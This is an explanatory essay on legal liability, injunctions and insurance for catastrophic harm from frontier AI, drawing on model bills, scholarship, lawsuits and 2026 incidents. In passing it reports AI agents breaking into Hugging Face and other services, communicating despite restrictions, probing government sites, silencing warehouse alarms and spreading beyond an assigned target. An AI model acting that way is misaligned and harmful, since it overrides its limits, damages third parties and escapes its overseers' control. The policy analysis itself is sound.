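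All other systems could qualify for a safe harbor, which moves a developer to a lighter liability rule or removes liability. In Aguirre's scheme, the lighter rule is ordinary negligence. A self-driving car would qualify because it is autonomous but narrow. So would a personal assistant that handles many tasks by itself but less well than a human expert, and a highly capable system that can only answer questions. A developer could also qualify by showing that its system was safe and controllable or used little computation. Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 operations and set the computation limit for the safe harbor at least ten times lower.

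The developer in the warehouse case used 2 × 10^26 operations, too many for that safe harbor. It might claim that its original model was passive because the start-up turned it into an agent. But Aguirre counts a model as passive only if it could do very little by itself "even under modest modification", and the start-up needed only a small amount of fine-tuning. He also counts the computation used for any larger model that helped train a smaller one, so a developer could not get under the limit by copying its best model into a compact version.

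Aguirre's scheme depends more on officials than the ARCH Act does. To claim any safe harbor except the computation limit, a developer submits a safety case to a government agency or an approved auditor. Judges could order a halt to dangerous training before anyone was hurt, and executives could face personal liability for gross negligence. The ARCH Act lets a developer release a model without consulting anyone, and a court later decides whether the harm was large enough.

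Classifying systems would be harder than counting deaths. An auditor would have to judge whether an agent performed below the level of a human expert, and on which tasks. Some systems may already meet all three of Aguirre's conditions. Ramakrishnan describes the general-purpose models of 2026 as increasingly able to make and carry out complex plans, and arguably better than nearly all humans at finding and exploiting software flaws.

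Aguirre hopes companies facing this liability would delay building such systems until they could control them. But he doesn't think liability is the right long-term tool for preventing large-scale harm. He proposed it partly because legislators could act on it quickly, whereas the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to take effect after it was proposed.

### Treating a model as a defective product

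Product liability is another route in American law to liability without proof of carelessness. It makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. Lawyers often call it strict, but the victim has to prove a defect, and courts often judge a product's design by asking roughly whether the manufacturer made reasonable choices. The Future of Life Institute regards proof of a defect as a serious obstacle, which is why the ARCH Act doesn't require it.

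Courts have not settled whether AI models are products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had been using the company's chatbots. A federal trial judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that such a chatbot is a product. The company had asked the court to dismiss the claims early, so the judge decided only that such claims could proceed, not that the chatbot was defective or had caused the death. Other trial judges don't have to follow the ruling. Ramakrishnan still considered the question open in 2026. A Missouri appeals court had treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product, while a California judge had refused to treat social media platforms as products.

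In any state that passed the Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, frontier models would be products and their developers would be the manufacturers. The bill sets no minimum amount of harm, so one death would be enough for it to apply. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider how well the developer had tested and secured it, and whether a person could realistically have stopped it in time. The warehouse owners could point out that the agent was able to silence the alarms that would have alerted the staff.

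The product bill also deals better with hidden evidence. A developer would have to keep test results, incident reports and logs for at least six years after releasing a model. If it couldn't produce them, the court could assume they would have counted against the developer. If the logs had gone missing, this rule would help the owners more than anything in the ARCH Act.

But the product bill is harsher on smaller companies. Distributors and deployers, the businesses that put a model to use, would be jointly and severally liable for harm they helped to cause. The warehouse company could therefore face a claim for the full $1.2 billion, which it would not face under the ARCH Act. The start-up might even count as a frontier developer, because the bill's definition covers any company that has done a large training run, as well as any that develops or controls a frontier model. The original developer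 could escape liability by proving that someone had altered its model in a way it couldn't reasonably have foreseen, but routine fine-tuning wouldn't qualify.

The institute's two bills are templates with a blank for the state's name, and neither is law by itself. The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, addresses similar issues at the national level. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Durbin connected the bill with protecting children online. It applies to any AI system, however little computation went into it, and covers psychological and financial harm as well as physical injury.

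Victims could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about what the system would do. They could also sue over a defective and unreasonably dangerous system, in which case the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". To prove careless design, victims would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which would be difficult if no developer knew how to build a safer agent. Deployers would generally drop out of a case if the developer could pay, but would take the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

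The AI LEAD Act went to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, according to the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us (*AI LEAD Act*, 2025). It had gone no further by June 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. It would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could give victims stronger protection, so a state could probably pass the ARCH Act as well.

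### Whether judges would call AI abnormally dangerous

The ARCH Act declares frontier AI development to be abnormally dangerous, so judges don't have to decide whether it is. Without such a law, they would probably consult the Restatements, summaries of American common law that courts often follow but don't have to. The most recent one requires that an activity pose a highly significant risk of physical harm despite reasonable care and that it not be in common use. The Future of Life Institute tried to meet both conditions in its 2024 proposal. An older version gives judges six factors to weigh, including how common the activity is.

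Like the institute, Weil believes that training frontier models is not a common activity. He also thinks that even with reasonable care, it may carry a highly significant risk of catastrophe, either through misuse or because the models act against their developers' intentions. He expects this second point to be controversial, and he has called treating any software project as abnormally dangerous "a substantial doctrinal innovation".

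One critic took this to mean that even Weil thought it "super unlikely" that advanced AI would meet the legal definition. Weil replied that the critic had misread him. He had predicted that judges who applied existing doctrine mechanically would probably not extend it to AI. But if the evidence persuades them that advanced AI could cause human extinction, he thinks they should extend it, because the doctrine is meant for risks that care can't remove. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also discusses laws that would announce strict liability before the first suitable case. A rule that a court adopts after a disaster can't influence the decisions that led to it.

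Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that frontier AI might qualify but note that courts rarely add activities to the list. They also point out that courts usually don't hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control. Ramakrishnan gives the example of guns, where courts have attributed the danger to their use rather than their sale. A developer that releases a model is more like a gun seller than a contractor who blasts rock, because the contractor sets off the explosion herself. The warehouse owners would therefore have a weak case under the common law.

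Accidents during a developer's own tests fit the doctrine better. A model that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face and several other services. Reuters reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had taken nearly a week to realize it was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that courts should apply strict liability to such cases. Courts have traditionally reserved it for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, as he admits, whereas the OpenAI model took answers to a test.

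Ramakrishnan expects the requirement that the activity be uncommon to become harder to meet as more developers, some of them abroad, build models with dangerous abilities. Much would depend on whether a judge defined the activity as using AI or as training a frontier model, since using AI is already far more common.

Ramakrishnan was one of van der Merwe's co-authors in 2024, when they thought strict liability for some AI risks deserved more study. By 2026 he opposed it, even for abnormally dangerous abilities. He argues that a developer would have to pay for all the harm from its model while other people got many of the benefits, so it might withhold features that were useful on balance. He imagines a criminal using a model that makes it much faster to send emails to spread malicious software to more computers, and doubts that any court would make the developer pay.

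Limiting strict liability to dangerous abilities would protect the email model's developer, but judges would then have to decide which abilities count. The ability to attack a power grid surely would, while whether finding software flaws counts might depend on how complicated the software is. The ARCH Act avoids these decisions by basing liability on the harm instead. If the email model met the Act's definition of a frontier model and the malicious software destroyed more than $1 billion of property, the developer would owe the full amount.

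In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that governments should address the problem of lost benefits by subsidizing useful kinds of AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how a developer trains its model to respond to particular requests. If a user asked about safe doses of a common medicine, the developer would still reduce its liability by having the model refuse to answer.

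Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's view that negligence law can't cover the decision to go ahead with a dangerous project. Weil argued in a July 2026 manuscript that if current science can't predict or prevent a model's harmful behavior, a court can't blame the developer for omitting a reasonable precaution, because there was none to take. Ramakrishnan answers that the release itself can be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, in which Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. By the same reasoning, a developer might be negligent if it released a model with a large risk that the developer couldn't control, although victims would still have to persuade a jury that the release was unreasonable.

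## When liability would stop a company from building

Strict liability would make a company pay for any catastrophe its model causes, however careful the company was. Aguirre hopes this would lead companies to hold off building full artificial general intelligence (AGI) until they could make it safe. Whether they would depends on the profit they expect, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and how much money a court could take from them.

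### The decision rule

In Filan's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil starts from the harm that AI could do to outsiders. If a criminal uses a model to empty a stranger's bank account, the price that the developer and its customer agreed on doesn't reflect the stranger's loss. Economists call such a loss an externality, and liability adds it to the developer's costs. Weil wants developers to be as cautious as they would be if they owned the world and stood to lose all of it.

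Let B be the profit a company expects from building a model, p the probability that the model causes a catastrophe, and H the harm in dollars. A company that would pay for all the harm builds only if:

B > p × H

But no company can pay more than it has. If A is everything a court could collect from it, the company builds if:

B > p × min(H, A)

min(H, A) is the smaller of H and A. Under a negligence rule, a developer that had taken reasonable care would expect to pay no damages, so it would build if it expected any profit.

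Suppose a company expects a profit of $50 billion and has $500 billion in assets, and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm. If the probability of catastrophe is 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected cost is only $5 billion because it can lose no more than its assets. It would build, and would do so even if it could pay in full. If the probability is 10%, the expected harm is $100 billion and the company's expected cost is $50 billion, which equals its expected profit, so it has no financial reason to prefer building or stopping. A company able to pay in full would stop at any probability above 5%.

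A larger catastrophe would not make the company any more cautious:

| Harm from the catastrophe | A company able to pay in full stops above | A company with $500 billion stops above |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 25% | 25% |
| $1 trillion | 5% | 10% |
| $10 trillion | 0.5% | 10% |
| $100 trillion | 0.05% | 10% |

Harm above $500 billion bankrupts the company, and any further harm costs it nothing more. A poorer company has even less to lose. If it had only $40 billion and could pay its profits out to shareholders before anyone sued, it would build even if it thought a catastrophe was certain.

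These figures support Aguirre's hope only for companies that are rich and already worried. In addition to liability, Aguirre would require developers of the most dangerous systems to guarantee safety before building them.

Liability is more likely to delay a model than to stop it. Suppose the company thinks its model has a 4% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, low enough that it would build the model even if it could pay for all the damage. Waiting six months for better safety tools would cut the chance to 3% but lose the company $7 billion in sales. If it could pay in full, waiting would save it $10 billion in expected damages, so it would wait. If it had only $500 billion in assets, it couldn't pay more than that, so waiting would save it only $5 billion and it would release the model immediately, without the better safety tools.

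Weil gives a similar example with a much smaller probability. If a company thinks a release carries a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, he wants it to wait until researchers have better tools for understanding models. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write regulations. At that value, eight billion deaths would cost $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of them has an expected cost of $80 billion, which is more than the $50 billion profit in the example. But a company that could lose at most $500 billion would count the same risk as only $500,000.

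Full liability can also stop worthwhile projects. Suppose a model would earn its developer $50 billion, bring everyone else $200 billion in benefits such as cheaper medicines, and cause $100 billion in expected harm. Society would gain a net $150 billion, but a developer paying for all the harm would lose $50 billion and wouldn't build the model. This is Ramakrishnan's objection about lost benefits. It applies most strongly to a developer that can pay in full, so a reform that made companies more able to pay would strengthen it.

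### Charging small accidents for possible catastrophes

Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a bankrupt company can't compensate the families of a million people. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the loss. If a model caused a small accident that could easily have been far worse, the developer would pay for the damage and for having risked a catastrophe.

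In simplified form, let q be the probability, at the time of release, that the model causes an accident small enough for victims to sue over. The punitive damages for such an accident are:

D = p × (H − A) ÷ q

The numerator is the expected harm that no court could collect. Dividing by q spreads this harm over the accidents that do reach court, so the developer pays the right amount on average. Weil would subtract the largest sum the company could insure rather than its assets, and would let developers prove how much insurance they could buy.

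Suppose the company with $500 billion in assets thinks its new model has a 6% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $60 billion, but the company faces only $30 billion, so it would ordinarily build. It also thinks there is a 25% chance of a smaller accident. A year after release, an agent that was supposed to test one hospital's computer security spreads to 40 others and does $200 million of damage before engineers shut it down. The punitive damages would be:

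D = 0.06 × ($1 trillion − $500 billion) ÷ 0.25 = $120 billion

If the company had known about this rule before building, it would have added 25% of $120 billion, or $30 billion, to its expected cost. The total would have been $60 billion, more than its profit, so it would not have built the model.

Weil would increase the charge for an accident if preventing that kind of accident would also make a catastrophe less likely. A company that learned to stop its agents from spreading between hospitals would probably be better at containing a more dangerous agent too. A court could learn little about catastrophic risk from a chatbot that quoted a customer the wrong air fare, so the chatbot's developer should owe little beyond the price of the ticket.

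American law doesn't allow such awards. Courts require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, as Weil acknowledges, so a developer that had taken reasonable care would owe none. The Constitution also limits the size of punitive damages relative to the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. The hospital award would be 600 times the compensation. At nine times, it would be $1.8 billion, or 1.5% of what the formula requires. A state legislature could drop the requirement of recklessness, but it couldn't change the constitutional limit.

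Filan also asks whether juries could apply a formula like this, since they might choose a number that felt right or just want to punish a large company. Weil expects each side to bring experts who disagree about the risk, and he accepts that juries would make mistakes. He thinks their awards only need to be right on average, because a company deciding whether to build cares about what it expects to pay.

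That argument works only if companies can pay the larger awards. Suppose the correct award is $400 billion, and juries are equally likely to choose $100 billion or $700 billion. The average award is correct, but a company with $500 billion can't pay the larger one in full. It would therefore expect to pay only $300 billion, and the juries' mistakes would make it less cautious.

Juries would also have to avoid judging with hindsight. After an accident, jurors know that the catastrophe didn't happen and that a particular safeguard failed. Weil would ask them what the developer should have believed about the risk when it decided to train or release the model. The accident is evidence about this, but a jury that relied on it too heavily would punish companies for bad luck.

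### Optimistic developers, foreign rivals and slow courts

The probability in the decision rule is the company's own estimate. Suppose the true probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe is 10%, but the managers believe it is 0.1%. They would expect to pay $500 million if the company's assets were limited, or $1 billion if it could pay in full, and would build in either case. Punitive damages might not worry them much, because managers who dismiss the risk may expect a jury to dismiss it too.

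Disagreement between companies makes this problem worse. If five developers each had $500 billion in assets and $50 billion in expected profit, and their risk estimates for similar models were 1%, 4%, 8%, 12% and 20%, the two with the highest estimates would stop. The other three would continue, including the one most likely to have underestimated the danger.

Some executives have publicly given much higher estimates. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. At 25%, the company in the example would expect to pay $125 billion and would stop building, but Anthropic has continued to build.

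But Amodei's figure covers AI as a whole, including other companies' models, so it can't simply replace p in the rule. Weil makes the same distinction about trials, where a jury would consider the risk from the system that caused the accident, not the probability that AI in general will cause human extinction.

Liability could also persuade an American company to stop building without stopping its foreign rivals. If an American and a foreign developer each posed an independent 6% risk of catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 12%, and stopping the American company would cut it to 6%. The reduction would be smaller if the foreign company then attracted the American company's engineers and customers and built faster. American victims could sue the foreign company, but if they could seize only $10 billion of its property, it would expect to pay no more than that, and a $50 billion profit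 would still justify building.

Companies might prefer to stop together so that none of them loses business to the others, but agreeing to do so has its own legal risks. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

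Slow courts weaken deterrence because a payment due years from now costs a company less than the same payment today. If the company would pay a $500 billion judgment eight years after release, and its managers discount future costs by 10% a year, they would treat the judgment as a cost of about $233 billion when deciding whether to build. They would build unless the probability of catastrophe exceeded about 21%, rather than 10%. If victims could identify the responsible model only half the time, that threshold would rise to about 43%. Interest added by the court would reduce the effect of the delay, but not the effect of victims failing to identify the model.

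Van der Merwe and his co-authors prefer regulation partly because courts are slow and the model a criminal used may be hard to identify. Weil replies that officials don't know how to make AI safe either. That is a reason regulation might fail too, but it doesn't solve either problem with liability. Leaving safety to the companies also works badly if they wrongly believe they already know how to build safely.

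### Whether small accidents would come first

Weil's proposal depends on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe. In the interview, he imagines a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second. To charge a developer for the combined $81 billion, a court would need to award $162 billion if a smaller accident had a 50% chance of happening. If the chance were 10%, the award would have to be $810 billion, which the company with $500 billion couldn't pay. The scheme would undercharge that company whenever the chance was below about 16%. The developer of a model that behaved well until it caused a catastrophe would never end up in court.

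Many smaller incidents have occurred in 2026. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that during the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents found ways to communicate with one another despite restrictions meant to prevent this. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists other incidents involving OpenAI's agents, including an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempts to hack American government websites.

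These incidents could help a jury apply Weil's proposal, at least to cyberattacks. The jury could reasonably ask what the Hugging Face agents would have done to a power company. The incidents are less useful for judging the risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, since precautions against hacking might do little to prevent that.

They have also led to pauses without an award of damages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber ability. In September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models after its agents probed government sites in unexpected ways. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* calls this the company's second pause in three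 months.

Florida had been suing OpenAI since June, so fear of liability may have contributed to the pauses. But worried staff, angry customers and the risk of new laws could also have caused them. The pauses are better evidence that accidents can change a company's plans than that the prospect of paying damages can do so.

### Court orders to stop

A company that faces damages can choose to build anyway and pay them. With an injunction, a court can order the company to stop, and executives who disobey can face fines or jail for contempt of court. A judge can issue an injunction before a catastrophe happens, and the order is just as binding if the company has too few assets to pay for the harm or its managers are optimistic about the risk. But the judge then has to decide how dangerous the technology is, which is the kind of decision that Weil wants to leave to the companies.

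A plaintiff can seek a temporary injunction while a case continues, or a permanent one after winning. When deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction, California judges consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much each side would suffer in the meantime. An AI company could show that a halt would cost it billions of dollars in sales. The plaintiff would have to persuade the judge that a future catastrophe was likely enough to justify the halt.

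On September 28, 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. According to Stan, he relies partly on the company's own calls for regulation, arguing that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". If a judge agreed, OpenAI could continue developing models once it had the guardrails, so the order would resemble a licensing requirement for one company. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

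In October, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the states want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values. If nobody can ensure this, the order would amount to a ban on such models.

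On November 12, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits went further and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits asked the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best ones on the day of the filing. They also asked it to bar the companies from letting AI systems carry out or direct research into more capable systems by themselves.

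The first request could be hard to apply. If a new model were better at chemistry but worse at finding software flaws, a judge would have to decide whether it was more capable overall. If the limit applied to each company separately, a company that was behind on November 12 would have to stay behind. If the limit took unreleased models into account, the companies with the strongest ones could still release them. Developers outside the case, including foreign ones, could carry on as before.

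The nonprofits are using California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek court orders but not damages. To sue, they must show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. In 2023, California's highest court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, where a doctors' group had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The nonprofits therefore have a plausible basis for suing without waiting for a catastrophe.

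The nonprofits then have to show that the companies are doing something unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful. Two concern systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control, and the nonprofits can point to actual incidents. Another is the development of AGI or superintelligence, which no California statute prohibits. The complaint also calls the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community. A judge could agree that the break-ins were a public nuisance and still find that they didn't justify stopping all work on stronger models.

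The companies could argue that California's legislature has already chosen to regulate frontier AI through reporting rather than a halt. That argument might not defeat the case. In *Cel-Tech* (1999), the state's highest court held that conduct is safe from a claim of unfair competition if a law permits it, but not if the law merely fails to prohibit it. But a judge might hesitate to stop the main work of five large companies when legislators had considered the same risks and decided against a halt.

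Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety problems in the nonprofits' complaint substantial but thinks the requested injunction will be much harder to win. He objects that the complaint equates an incomplete understanding of AI models with an inability to control them. Engineers and doctors also use aircraft and drugs whose behavior they can't predict with certainty. The comparison is weaker for models that have already broken out of their test environments, and the nonprofits' best chance may be a narrower order addressing those breakouts. As of November 13, the companies had not filed a response and the court had not ruled.

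## Damages too large to pay, and the role of insurance

A court can't collect damages from a company with no money, though it can still order the company to stop. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it owes. The deterrence formula allows for this by counting harm only up to the value of the company's assets. The best-known remedy is compulsory insurance, which could also halt AI development if insurers refused to sell the policies.

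### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in damage, but the utility can't lose more than $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the risk and then spend too little on running it safely.

When damages could exceed a company's assets, strict liability gives it less incentive to invest in safety than negligence does. Suppose an AI company has $10 billion in assets, and its model has a 3% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A $250 million safety program would cut the chance to 1%, which reduces the expected harm by $2 billion. Under strict liability, the company can pay at most $10 billion, so the program lowers its expected payment from $300 million to $100 million. That $200 million saving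 is less than the program's cost, so the company skips it. Under negligence, if courts regard the program as reasonable care, a company that runs it owes nothing. The company then has reason to run the program, because avoiding the full $300 million expected payment is worth more than the $250 million cost.

Negligence has this advantage only if judges can tell which precautions were reasonable, which Weil doubts they can do for frontier AI.

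A company in this position has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. If he bought full coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses he could never have paid himself. A government that wants such people insured usually has to require it.

### Making companies able to pay

Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for some of the risk in advance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he expects to pay $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, so he has a stronger reason to consider whether the activity is worthwhile.

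Whether mandatory insurance makes a company more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. In Shavell's 1986 paper, a utility with $200 million has to buy a $1 billion policy. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may cut back on training, because the insurer now bears the loss. This problem would be acute for an AI insurer, which could easily check that a developer ran a safety test but would struggle to judge whether the test could detect a dangerous ability.

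A second remedy is to require a minimum level of assets. This keeps out companies with little to lose, but it also keeps out some that should be allowed to operate. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant whose owner could afford the expected accident losses of $100,000 but would be excluded by a requirement to hold $2 million in assets. He shows that the best minimum is always lower than the full harm, because a company that could pay for nearly all of the harm already has nearly the right incentives.

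AI developers could also pay into a common fund after an accident. If five developers each promised $20 billion, victims could collect $100 billion, and each developer would have a reason to watch the others. But a developer that caused $100 billion of harm would pay only a fifth of the cost, so the fund would compensate victims better than it would deter any one developer.

The fourth remedy is to make executives personally liable, as Aguirre proposes for gross negligence. No executive could pay for a catastrophe, but the prospect of losing a personal fortune might deter someone who would risk the company's bankruptcy. Shavell adds that prison can deter people who have too little money to fear a lawsuit. Companies often promise to cover their executives' legal costs and buy insurance for them, so such a law would need to restrict both.

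### No cap and no required insurance in the ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act does not require developers to carry insurance or hold minimum assets, and it does not cap damages. The lack of these requirements hardly matters for a loss like the $1.2 billion in the warehouse case if the developer is rich. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's October filing to sell shares to the public, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, more than a hundred times that loss. If Anthropic's model did $1 trillion of harm, the money would cover about 13%, even if victims received all of it. They might receive less, because Anthropic also had roughly $800 billion in commitments for computing power, and its suppliers could compete with the victims in a bankruptcy.

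The lack of a cap matters most for harms that a company can pay for. Anthropic, with $131 billion, would owe all of a $100 billion loss under the Act, but only $16 billion if liability were capped at that amount.

Under the Act, a company could also make itself judgment-proof on purpose. A parent company might put a dangerous project in a subsidiary with few assets and let the subsidiary's own staff manage it day to day. The parent could then argue that it was a passive investor, which the Act exempts. American courts sometimes make a parent pay a subsidiary's debts, but usually only if the parent has abused the separation between them. Requiring each developer to hold minimum assets or carry insurance would make this much harder.

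Board members are exempt unless they manage the AI work day to day. Read literally, the definition of a frontier developer could include a chief executive, since it covers any person who controls a developer through day-to-day authority over its models. The executive would then be personally liable for a catastrophe without proof of fault, a far harsher rule than Aguirre's. If the institute intended this, a state legislature would do well to make it explicit.

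### Insurers as a private licensing office

Suppose a state amended the Act to require developers to hold a $10 billion insurance policy before each large training run. If no insurer would write one, large training runs in that state would stop, creating a de facto pause even though no official had rejected an application. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, warns that an activity nobody will insure is effectively prohibited. He sees this as a danger to the economy, but a pause campaigner might welcome it.

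If insurance were mandatory, insurers would in effect decide which developers could operate, but they would not decide as a licensing agency does. An insurer might refuse a policy because the model was dangerous, or because the insurer had already sold too much cover to technology companies. It would not normally have to give the developer a hearing or an appeal. Another insurer, eager for the premium, might cover a reckless developer.

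The effect of an insurance requirement would depend on the sum that legislators chose. Large developers could probably buy a $100 million policy, so requiring one would change little. At $10 billion, developers might be able to afford the premium but find no insurer willing to sell. If insurers put the yearly chance of a full loss at 2%, a fair premium would be $200 million, a little over 1% of the $16.3 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026.

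Developers might avoid the test by insuring themselves. Many large companies own a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can set money aside, but it is not independent of the company whose risks it is supposed to judge. Trout therefore argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that developers should not be allowed to use such a captive to meet an insurance requirement. He would also limit the requirement to catastrophic risks, arguing that unhappy customers already give companies a reason to be careful about ordinary product failures.

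Insurers have halted activity before, even where no law required a policy. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, and many then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Banks often required such cover before lending. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) reports that this halted major construction projects and commercial aviation until the government supplied insurance at subsidized rates. Activity resumed even though buildings were no safer from terrorists. A halt in AI development that began with insurers could also end with taxpayers taking on the risk.

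### What insurers cover in 2025 and 2026

The largest reported policy for a frontier developer would cover less than a third of a $1 billion loss. According to Insurance Journal (2025), people familiar with OpenAI's insurance said the company had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another person put the figure much lower. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker OpenAI had used, said insurers broadly lacked "enough capacity" for companies that provide models. OpenAI had considered setting investors' money aside, perhaps in a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it insures.

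Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company survived this easily, so a lack of insurance doesn't by itself make a rich developer judgment-proof. But *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the filing that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

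Businesses that only use AI may also lose cover. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by Verisk, which supplies insurers with policy wording. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a company's products or finished work. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion, which removes cover for almost any use or development of AI from policies that protect directors, professionals and managers of benefit plans.

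*The coverage gap* reports that AIG, Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests, according to Allen. These approvals don't show how many policies contain the exclusions, and in July 2026 someone at Verisk who helped draft them didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Many older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover it by accident. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the risk from AI agents as largely unpriced in existing insurance.

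The exclusions would make frontier developers an even more attractive target for lawsuits. If the start-up's policy in the warehouse case excluded damage from AI products, the owners of the spoiled goods would have even less reason to sue the start-up instead of the developer.

### Covering a catastrophe without a record of past ones

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that campaigners fear. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, replies that every new risk lacks a record. By the 1970s, insurers with very little data estimated that a serious nuclear incident would occur about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government report estimated once in 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate proved roughly right.

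This is good evidence that insurers can beat official experts, but the risk from reactors is easier to price than the risk from frontier models. A reactor runs for decades with much the same design, and a hundred reactors produce a hundred reactor-years of experience every year. Developers replace their best models within months, and the new ones may have abilities that no earlier model had. Trout accepts that this pace is a difficulty and suggests that insurers test the models directly, which is much cheaper than testing a reactor to destruction.

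Insurers can also learn from imagined disasters. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* recommends copying the federal terrorism insurance program, which collects data every year in an exercise that resembles a war game. An insurer could use such an exercise to see that a single faulty model would produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day, but it would learn less about how likely that was.

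Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would price policies in a way that made developers safer. There is some support for this in cyber insurance, where Trout concedes that some insurers have paid for lawyers who kept investigators' findings from the insured company after a security breach, to avoid creating evidence of carelessness. Trout thinks strict liability would reduce this temptation, because hiding evidence of carelessness saves less money if carelessness no longer matters in court.

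For frontier AI, he proposes a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the developers would own together. Its members would want strict safety rules because they would have to pay for one another's disasters. If developers refused to form one, the government could require catastrophe cover and make insurers offer it jointly. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), an earlier proposal, follows the nuclear model more closely. Developers alone would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit. The limit would help insurers to offer cover, but victims or taxpayers would bear the losses above it.

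Allen also favors a government backstop modeled on nuclear insurance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) goes further, proposing that the government insure developers against risks too large for any private company to cover. The paper presents this as an alternative to Weil's punitive damages, because courts may struggle to identify which small accidents indicate a risk of catastrophe, and developers may consider lawyers a safer investment than precautions.

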